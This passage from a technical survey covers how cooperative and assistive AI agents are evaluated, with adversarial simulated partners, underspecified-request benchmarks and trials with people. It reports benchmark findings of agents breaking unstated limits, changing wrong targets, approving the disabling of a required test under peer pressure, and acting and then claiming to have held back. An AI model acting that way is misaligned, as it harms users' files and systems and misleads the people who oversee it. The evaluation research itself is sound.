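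He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, address this with a method called RIGID. It trains a simulated person to make a robot fail while still moving naturally. The simulated person maximises

−(robot's reward) − λ × (difference from ordinary movement)

where λ sets how much natural movement matters. The table uses made-up numbers for a robot that helps someone seated in a chair. Bold marks the behaviour with the highest score at each λ.

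| Behaviour | Robot's reward | Difference from ordinary movement | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves as usual | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | **−100** |
| Stretches an arm out early | 20 | 2 | −20 | **−30** | −220 |
| Flails both arms | −50 | 30 | **50** | −100 | −2,950 |

At λ = 0, the search finds flailing, which would make almost any robot fail, and at λ = 100 it finds no failures. The useful results come from values in between, where a small and plausible change in the person's movement causes the robot to fail. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so RIGID repeats the search with many values.

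To measure how natural a movement is, the researchers train a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the adversary's movements from those of an ordinary simulated person. The adversary's movement counts as natural if the discriminator classifies it as the ordinary person's.

RIGID plots each adversary on a graph, with how natural its movements are on the horizontal axis and how badly the robot does on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A line through the outermost points shows the worst failure found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under this line means a more robust robot.

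The area can hide important differences, just as an average can. Suppose one robot fails completely when naturalness is below 0.5 and works perfectly above it. Another is halfway between perfect performance and complete failure at every level. Both have an area of 0.5, but only the second performs poorly with people who move normally. He and colleagues also advise looking at the whole curve, because a robot with a small area may still have a few dangerous failures.

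### The itch-scratching robot

The researchers tested RIGID on a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for a person in a chair. The itch is on the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows which. The robot and the person both earn reward when the robot scratches the right place, and lose reward if it touches the person anywhere else. The robot succeeds if it keeps up useful contact for 25 of the 100 time steps.

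He and colleagues created an ordinary simulated person by training it together with a robot. They then froze the person's policy and trained a new robot to help. The new robot succeeded almost every time, but RIGID found many movements by the simulated person, with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, that made the robot fail. In some of these failures, the robot hit the person's head.

They then compared four ways of training the robot:

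- standard reinforcement learning with one simulated person;
- training with three simulated people, who had learned from different random starting points;
- PALM, which learns to recognise differences between people from a wider range of simulated behaviour (it is unrelated to the language-model algorithm of the same name);
- further training of the standard robot, with adversaries from RIGID as its partner 15% of the time.

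| Training | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

He et al. write that existing methods for improving robustness, including PALM, reduce the area compared with standard training, but PALM's area is larger in their own figures. Training with three people did reduce the area, though the robot then failed to help in 17% of ordinary cases.

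The smaller differences may be due to chance. The table gives one area for each method, with no margin of error. The researchers acknowledge some randomness in the curves, and two robots that differed only in the random seed for their standard training had noticeably different curves.

Retraining made the largest difference and didn't lower the success rate. However, the researchers hand-picked the adversaries that hurt the robot's performance most while still moving fairly naturally. RIGID both supplied these training examples and measured the improvement, so the result shows that developers can fix the kind of failure RIGID finds, but not that the robot will handle other kinds better.

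### Do the failures resemble real ones?

He and colleagues checked the curves for two robots with real people in virtual reality. Eight people who had never used the robots interacted with them normally, and one of the researchers tried to make the robots fail. In every case, RIGID had found behaviour that was at least as natural as what these people did and more harmful to the robot. The researcher also found it easier to break the robot with the larger area, which began to rotate out of control when the researcher just stretched out an arm.

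Fifteen other people compared RIGID's movements with the users' movements. When the two movements in a pair had similar naturalness scores, they saw no large difference in how closely each resembled the ordinary simulated person's movements. In two checks with five people each, ratings of danger and naturalness were also consistent with RIGID's scores.

These checks support using RIGID to find failures and rank robots, but they don't show that it finds every failure. When the researchers replaced the discriminator with a different measure of naturalness, the search found some failures that the original version had missed.

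The main weakness is that "natural" means similar to a simulated person. The discriminator was trained on 40 recordings of simulated movement, about ten minutes in total. It might classify the movements of a real user with a tremor or a stiff shoulder as unnatural. A robot could then hurt that user while appearing safe with people who move naturally. He and colleagues say that recordings of real people could replace the simulated ones.

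The discriminator also evaluates each moment separately, so it can't detect an odd sequence of ordinary positions. As a result, RIGID mostly finds failures that depend on where the person's body is, and may miss those that depend on timing.

Each curve requires 54 training runs and 648 hours on a processor core. The method also needs a task in which an adversary can easily learn, so it may not work where rewards are rare.

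In the shared folder, a similar search could train a simulated user to make the agent delete the wrong files while behaving like users in the developers' records. The search might find a user who copies files to an archive drive before deleting the originals, which makes it look as if the user wants to get rid of the files. It could find this user only if the records included enough similar behaviour for it to count as natural.

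### Choosing partners for the test

Developers also need to know how an agent performs with a wide range of plausible partners. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found problems with the usual kinds of test partner. Trials with real people are expensive, and researchers can't repeat them exactly. Programs that imitate people don't capture all of their behaviour. Agents trained by self-play are easy to produce, but they often resemble the partners that the tested agent trained with. Partners that move at random are unfamiliar to the tested agent but have no skill.

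ZSC-Eval generates partners by giving them preferences. In Overcooked, a partner earns the ordinary game reward plus or minus points for particular events, such as gaining 10 points or losing 20 for picking up an onion. Each partner has preferences about at most three events, which keeps its behaviour from becoming too strange. The researchers train each partner together with its best response, and discard any partner that can't deliver a single soup even with that help.

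This produced up to 194 candidates per kitchen, many of which called for the same kind of help. ZSC-Eval therefore chooses partners whose best responses differ, much as Rahman and colleagues do when they build coverage sets for training. It describes each best response by how often various events occur, then looks for a group with a large *determinant*, a number that grows as the descriptions become less alike. For two descriptions scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99, and identical descriptions give 0. ZSC-Eval also includes less-trained versions of the chosen partners to vary their skill.

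The score for each partner is

(reward of the tested agent with this partner) / (reward of the best response with this partner)

Suppose an agent earns 100 points with a skilled partner, when the best response to that partner would earn 200, and 45 points with a clumsy partner, when the best response would earn 50. Its scores, as percentages of the best response's reward, are 50% and 90%. Average reward would make the agent look better with the skilled partner, although that is where it falls furthest short of the best response. The score also expresses regret, since a score of 50% means a regret of half the possible reward.

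Wang and colleagues then combine the scores by averaging the middle half. This makes the result statistically steadier, but it discards the worst quarter of the scores, where serious failures would appear. They also recommend reporting the spread of scores, but only across the middle half. Developers who care about robustness should also report the score with the worst partner.

### Agreement with human players

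To check the simulated partners, Wang and colleagues had 145 people play with agents trained by different methods, then ranked five of the methods by score. They compared this ranking with the rankings from three sets of simulated partners, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
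| Imitations of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval agreed best with the human results overall, but the comparison covered only five methods in two kitchens. In one of those kitchens, Coordination Ring, it agreed with the human results no better than imitations of people did.

The comparison may also favour one training method. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences, and ZSC-Eval generates its test partners in much the same way. That method ranked first in 48% of the Overcooked comparisons, more than any other. The human trial suggests the similarity wasn't the only reason, since people also scored highest with this method in Counter Circuit, though it came third in Coordination Ring.

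ZSC-Eval found that every method it tested did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Training with a larger group of partners also helped less when the test partner was an expert. The researchers suspect that current methods don't produce enough different kinds of expert for agents to practise with.

Testing with a good set of partners is of little use if the task is too easy. In two popular Overcooked kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, even self-play agents did well, and the methods had nearly the same scores. The differences became clearer when Wang and colleagues added more recipes or changed the kitchen so that players had to share space and equipment.

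Yang and colleagues tested their agent PIP with 12 unfamiliar partners, chosen using ZSC-Eval's selection method. In a burrito-making version of the cooking game, they defined preferences about nine behaviours in three groups of three. Each partner independently liked or disliked each of the three behaviours in one group, which gave 2³ = 8 possible partners per group and 24 in total. No partner combined unusual preferences from different groups. PIP played in both positions, five times each, because an agent with a limited view may do well from one side of a kitchen and badly from the other.

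### Keeping test partners separate

Developers can overfit to a test by adjusting an agent until it does well with particular simulated partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* by keeping their partners on a private server. Their test uses Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Researchers must register in advance and can run one evaluation of 1,000 games.

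The simulated partners learned from more than 100,000 games between people. Two partners trained only by imitation often failed when they played with copies of themselves, scoring zero in 76% and 66% of three-player games. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits, cut the rate of zero scores to below 0.4%. The final versions gave hints about as often as people do. However, all the recorded players belonged to one online community with shared conventions, and the researchers have not yet tested the partners in games with people.

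Their results also show that averages can mislead. In two-player games, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with partners of varied skill, had a mean score of 14.01 out of 25 and a median of 16. Other-Play, another method, had almost the same mean, 13.91, but a median of 19. A mean that low with a median that high implies that Other-Play averaged less than 9 points in the worse half of its games. A user would find it excellent in many games and nearly useless in others.

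Another safeguard is to test agents with a different kind of partner from the ones they trained with. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, train agents with partners that learned by reinforcement learning and test them with partners that follow hand-written rules. They test unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar kitchens separately, so developers can see which causes a failure. The agents were meant to adapt from the record of play so far, without further training, but they often did worse than random baselines and showed no clear improvement as the games went on.

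The partners in that benchmark never change their policies, but *ConventionPlay* (2026) also includes partners that adapt. It starts with partners that follow fixed rules, then trains adaptive partners to work well with various groups of them. To do well, an agent has to find out which conventions its partner can follow.

Some recent work still relies on a small pool of standard agents. For example, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests with agents from six well-known training methods and reports average team reward. The paper keeps these test partners out of the agent's development and swaps player positions. But such a small pool may not include the odd behaviour that causes rare failures, and an average could hide a failure with one partner.

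### A practical order for the tests

Developers can save effort by starting with the cheapest tests:

1. Check that the agent can do the task alone, if the task allows it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) does this because a model that can't solve a task alone reveals nothing about its teamwork when it fails in a team.
2. Run the unit tests after every change to the agent. A pass means that the agent handles the problems its developers have already thought of.
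3. Try the agent with unfamiliar partners who need different kinds of help, in every role the agent may have. Report the worst result as well as the average. A good result shows that the agent can work with a range of partners, but only within the preferences and skills the developers chose to vary.
4. Search for natural behaviour that makes the agent fail. Turn some of the failures into new unit tests and use others for retraining, so that the tests don't simply repeat the training examples. If the search finds nothing, the agent may be robust or the search may be too weak.
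5. Run one final test with partners that the developers have never used to adjust the agent. If they change the agent because of the result, they need new partners for the next final test.

The number of test sessions limits how low a failure rate developers can establish. If an agent completes 300 independent sessions without a serious failure, its developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, an agent that handles 100,000 folders could cause almost 1,000 serious failures. The developers would need about 30,000 sessions without a serious failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

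Even that calculation assumes real users resemble the simulated ones. If every simulated user wants either to delete all duplicates or to keep every file, the agent can pass all 30,000 sessions and still delete the linked copies that a real user wanted to keep.

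## Testing language-model agents with incomplete requests and difficult teammates

Researchers can make a language-model agent's objective uncertain by removing information from its instructions. They write a complete request and a second version that omits something the agent needs, then judge the agent by the complete request in both cases. Because the task stays the same, any drop in performance comes from the missing information.

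A complete request for the shared folder might read: "Delete files with identical contents and keep the newest copy. Look only in the 2026 subfolder. Don't touch a copy that a colleague's document links to." The first sentence gives the goal, the second the context and the third a limit. A tester could replace the goal with the vaguer "sort out the duplicates", or remove the limit and see whether the agent deletes linked copies.

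### Unclear goals, context and limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 48 office and computing tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a directory. Each task has a complete request and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the limits are either blurred or missing. For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version with a blurred goal asks for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal gives only the file's location.

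The researchers ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. Each of the 20 combinations attempted each version three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. An agent succeeds if it both completes the task and complies with the request. It completes the task if it produces the right result by the required steps. It complies if it breaks none of the limits in the complete request, including limits it never saw.

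| Version of the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
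| Limits blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the blurred and missing versions. Some of the agents that didn't complete the task behaved sensibly, because stopping to ask for the goal counts as not completing it. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points and used the most text, probably because agents searched for and compared possible sources.

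Unclear limits reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points. The agents finished the job while breaking rules that nobody had clearly stated. A developer who measured only completion would see no harm in leaving the limits out, since agents completed 77.5% of tasks without them and 77.0% with them.

An innocent omission would probably do less harm than the success rate of zero suggests. In the scheduling task, the complete request bans the agent from opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data. The version without limits drops the ban and the warnings, and it tells the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, so an agent that does so is following its instructions. The blurred version keeps a ban on material that is clearly secret, but its tool descriptions also make the packet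 sound necessary.

### What questions could have recovered

Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated what answers would have achieved. If an agent asked a question in a run, they replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the same task with the complete request. Suppose an agent fails all three runs of a task when the request omits the goal, but asks a question in one of them. With the complete request, it succeeds in two of three runs. Its estimated success rate then rises from 0 to (0 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or 22%.

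Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, raising success from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. The estimate for a blurred goal was lower, although agents did better with a blurred goal than a missing one when nobody answered. Agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing, presumably because an empty request is easier to notice than a vague one.

For missing limits, the estimated gain was only 3.2 points. The few agents that asked would have succeeded about 65% of the time with the complete request, but their questions covered 4.2% of the failures that full information could have prevented. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists. Similarly, the folder agent could not learn that linked copies mattered because it had never considered objective C.

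These estimates are probably optimistic because they assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had known it from the start. An agent that opened a forbidden file and then asked a question is scored as if it had never opened the file. Huang and colleagues also leave out the time and text the exchange would have used.

### Complete requests are a poor guide to incomplete ones

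The two GPT-5.6 models in AM-Bench, Sol and Luna, had the highest success rates with complete requests. Across the six incomplete versions, they came fourth and fifth out of five, with 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8%.

The harness also affected performance, but no harness was best for every model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success with incomplete requests by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

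Codex had the highest average of the harnesses but was less reliable than NullClaw. Given three attempts at each incomplete request, agents in Codex succeeded at least once on 36.1% of requests, but all three times on only 9.7%. The figures for NullClaw were 28.1% and 12.1%, so a user who gives the agent the same kind of job every week might prefer NullClaw.

### Acting on the wrong target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, looked more closely at what agents do when an incomplete request could lead them to cause damage. Their test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. The requests vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they name the target (four levels) and how far a mistake would spread (two levels), which gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 requests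 in all. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have.

Vague descriptions of the target did the most harm. When the agent acted on a request that named the target exactly, it changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of runs. When it acted on the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", that figure fell to 8.6%, and it changed a wrong target in 75.1% of runs. A vague description of the action did less harm, reducing safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%.

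The five combinations of model and harness overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted.

The stakes hardly affected how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected shared or live systems. The stakes should strongly affect a good decision-maker's choice. For example, if the folder agent is 90% sure the user wants duplicates deleted, deleting them gains 7 points on average when a mistake loses 20 points, but loses 11 points on average when a mistake loses 200.

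How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. The harness mattered too. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions.

All the agents worked without human approval on simplified copies of real systems, so these rates don't predict how often an agent would cause damage if someone had to confirm its actions. The scoring also accepts only one action as correct for each task, so it may penalise a reasonable alternative.

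### Knowing when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in the first task of each pair. The second is identical except for one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that never deleted anything would avoid every wrong deletion, but it would not score well on this test because it would fail tasks that require it to act.

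The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models were right in 80.6% of cases where they should act and 59.1% of cases where they shouldn't. They did best when they lacked a tool they needed, with 67% of pairs correct, and worst when the evidence conflicted, with 28%. They correctly held back about as often when the task would change something as when it only called for a report. This fits the finding in UnderSpecBench that consequences have little effect on what agents do.

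When the agents should have held back, they behaved in four ways:

- In 59.9% of runs, they held back and refused or asked a question.
- In 19.7%, they went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never told the user there was a problem.
- In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back.

The last group is small but the most worrying, because the user believes nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence, so many of these failures were not due to a lack of information.

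Liu and colleagues generated the tasks automatically, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. The models date from May 2026 or earlier. A refusal and a useful question receive the same score, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would find out what the user wanted.

### When a teammate causes trouble

An agent may have a clear task but need information from someone who doesn't offer it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* tests this and seven other teamwork problems, with 30 tasks for each. The tested model joins a team of two to five, in which one teammate follows a branching script and any others are language models. Language-model judges classify each of the tested model's messages, for example as agreeing or objecting, and the classification determines the scripted teammate's next line.

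Each of the 19 models did every task in three settings: alone with all the facts, with a scripted teammate who behaved well, and with one who caused trouble. Only tasks that a model could solve alone counted towards its score. Scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points when the teammate caused trouble. Gemini 4 Argon, set to reason at length, had the highest score, 82.2 out of 100.

The table shows average scores for five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and for seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download.

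| What goes wrong | Leading models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 | 78 |
| A teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut | 96 | 75 |
| A teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't see that it matters | 88 | 30 |
| A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem | 83 | 53 |
| A weaker model has cheated, and the tested model takes over its work | 81 | 45 |
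| The team needs something that is nobody's job | 73 | 16 |
| A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 | 9 |
| A teammate demands a worse deal and threatens to leave | 16 | 25 |

Three of these problems resemble working for a user whose objective is unknown. The closest is the one where a teammate has the deciding fact, because a user may know that documents link to the duplicates without thinking to mention it. The agent also has to draw information out of the upset teammate, and when a job has no owner, the agent has to notice an unstated need. Apart from the takeover tasks, these three problems show the widest gaps between leading and open-weight models.

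The test in the last row requires the model to find out what each side needs and propose the split that is best for both. Leading models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs but accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%. Those agreements still achieved about 95% of the possible joint value, so the harm was smaller than the low score suggests.

On the three most relevant problems, models usually failed because they didn't notice the problem. They had shown that they recognised it in only 12% to 20% of those failures, compared with 63% to 88% for the other five problems. These figures are minimums, because a model can notice a problem without saying so. In a closer study of unassigned jobs, six models acted in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed that a job needed doing. When a supplier warned a purchasing team of a price rise, for example, GPT-6 Astra found an absent colleague's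 order and placed it in time. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice four times but protected only its own orders.

Noticing was harder when the agent had more to do. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday and 72% on a busy one. More reasoning time raised scores for taking initiative by 8.4 points on average.

Group pressure can also weaken an agent's judgement. Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. Three other leading models never approved it.

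All the teammates in this benchmark are scripts or language models. Each task defines success in advance, so the agent has to discover facts and needs but never has to work out whose idea of success to follow. The results are therefore indirect evidence of how an agent would help a person.

### Language models in the role of the user

AM-Bench didn't answer agents' questions, partly so that its results wouldn't depend on how a particular user replied. Tests that do include replies usually have a language model play the user. In τ-bench, for example, the simulated customer has a written goal, such as returning an order. A run succeeds if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the one expected state and the agent's messages contain the required information.

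According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), τ-bench tells its simulated user to reveal information gradually, and the user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. It therefore can't decide that it no longer wants the purchase. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer tests that tie the simulated user more closely to the agent's work. τ²-bench connects the user to the state of the environment, Cowork-Gym lets it see the workspace, and SWE-Together rebuilds real developers' sessions and adapts their feedback to a new agent.

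In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user in τ-bench with 451 people and kept the same agent and 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the user, up to 77.8% of the time. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulated users they tested.

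| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give names, order numbers and dates right away, while people often opened with a line like "I need help with a return". An agent that does well with these simulated users may have had little practice at finding out what is missing. A prompt based on these findings made some of the simulated users' habits more like people's but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

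The study also casts doubt on τ-bench's scoring. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in this version of τ-bench.

### Which users the simulation leaves out

Simulated users reproduce results with real people less accurately for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, though only 22 people in that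 age group spoke AAVE. Results with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers.

The errors went in both directions. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Chance may explain part of the first difference, because the agent can fail a task five times in a row by bad luck. Chance can't easily explain the second, since the agent's average across all the shopping tasks was above 60%.

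An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

### Whether simulated users object when people would

An agent can learn what a user wants from their objections, so a simulated user needs to object when a real user would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used real conversations in which an assistant challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna, given the same conversations, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

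Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if a language-model judge considered the assistant correct, and 49% if not. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one conversation about black holes, Luna played a user who had made a mistaken claim. The assistant agreed with the claim, and Luna corrected it.

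If other simulated users behave this way, they may object when an agent gets a fact wrong but not when it goes against their wishes. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to a challenge more like real users, although they objected too often overall. The conversations were ordinary chats in which the user had stated an opinion, so the pattern may differ when an agent is carrying out a task.

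### Checking the simulated user

Developers can measure how realistic a simulated user is, but the measurements may miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, ignoring the user's limits, stopping too early or approving broken work. They applied four existing sets of checks. Three detected five or six of the faults, and the fourth detected none. None of the four sets detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, and some overall scores were higher for simulated users that accepted broken work.

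The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the checks. The checks test whether simulated users rank agents correctly, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to the goals, limits and manner of the person it represents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied these checks to six simulated users that replayed 351 real sessions, and none was best in all three respects. The one that ranked agents most accurately was not the most faithful to individual people, so developers may need different simulated users for comparing agents and for finding out which people an agent serves poorly.

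Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents on a broad set of tasks with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area of use. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated result doesn't support a claim about real users. The people in their study played customers with assigned goals, so it couldn't show how an agent copes with someone who hasn't yet decided what they want.

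## Measuring performance and trust in trials with people

Trials with people can expose problems that tests with simulated users miss. People lose patience, misread the agent, change their habits to suit it and decide whether they want to use it again. But most trials involve a few dozen people for an hour or two, so they can't show how often rare failures occur or what happens after months of use. Their results also apply best to people who resemble the participants.

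### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 40 people use the shared-folder agent, and it never deletes a file that someone wanted to keep. If the chance of such a failure is p for each user, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^40, which is 5% when p = 7.2%. The trial therefore rules out failure rates above about 7% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates.

| Users, none of whom had a failure | Failure rates the trial can't rule out |
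|---|---|
| 16 (as many as tried AssistanceZero) | up to 17% |
| 40 | up to 7.2% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

If a trial has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of users gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 users without a failure.

The calculation is based on the number of independent users, and extra sessions with the same people are a poor substitute for more users. Suppose 2% of users copy files to an archive drive before deleting the originals, and the agent always misreads this habit. A group of 40 testers has a 45% chance of including nobody with the habit, whether each tester does one session or 35.

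A trial large enough to show which of two agents people work with better can still be much too small to show that either is safe. If each person tries both agents, and the average difference in their scores is half the standard deviation of those differences, a trial with about 34 people has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What to measure

No single measure covers everything that matters to a user. For the shared folder, developers could record four things:

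- **Joint result:** how closely the finished folder matches what the user wanted.
- **Effort saved:** the user's time and actions compared with doing the job alone, including time spent answering questions and undoing mistakes.
- **Corrections:** how often the user fixed the agent's mistakes, how often the user reversed something the agent had got right, and how often the agent caught the user's mistakes.
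- **Opinions:** whether the user understood the agent, trusted it and would choose it again.

Users can badly misjudge how much effort they saved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by 19%.

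Those tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the same research group warned that selection effects may have distorted its February 2026 follow-up trial, and called the result for newly recruited programmers "very weak evidence". Selection effects can arise if, for example, people who depend on AI refuse to do tasks without it.

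Some of the effort may also fall on other people. In the shared folder, a colleague might spend an hour repairing links that the agent broke. *Vibe Coding* describes records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents grew several times faster. These records can't show that AI caused the increases, but they are a reason to measure the effects on other people as well as on the person using the agent.

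### Similar scores, different opinions

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) shows that people can dislike an agent even when they score well with it. The researchers compared two agents that play the card game Hanabi. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play was trained with a reinforcement learning method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to prefer Other-Play and score higher with it.

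Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers varied the order. After each game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I do not trust the agent", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. Of the eight direct comparisons, only the one about mental workload showed no clear difference.

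Three participants scored 24 out of 25 points in a game with Other-Play. All three had much higher totals with Other-Play than with SmartBot, yet they expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 28 |
| B | 68 | 48 |
| C | 70 | 35 |

Experienced players were the most critical of Other-Play, while novices and experts rated SmartBot about equally. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. One participant complained of giving the agent information that "he just throws away". Some people reported low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate, so a low workload rating isn't always a good sign.

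With only 29 participants, the study could have missed a real difference in scores. It also compared just two agents, so it can't show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger Hanabi study, in which 241 people rated some learned agents among the best. Team score was still a weak guide to people's ratings. The correlation was 0.35, so score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without an agent that played at random, the correlation fell to 0.20, or about 4% of the variation.

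Researchers can make participants' opinions of an agent easier to interpret by asking the same questions about a human partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this purpose, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person and with two agents.

### Trust and reliance

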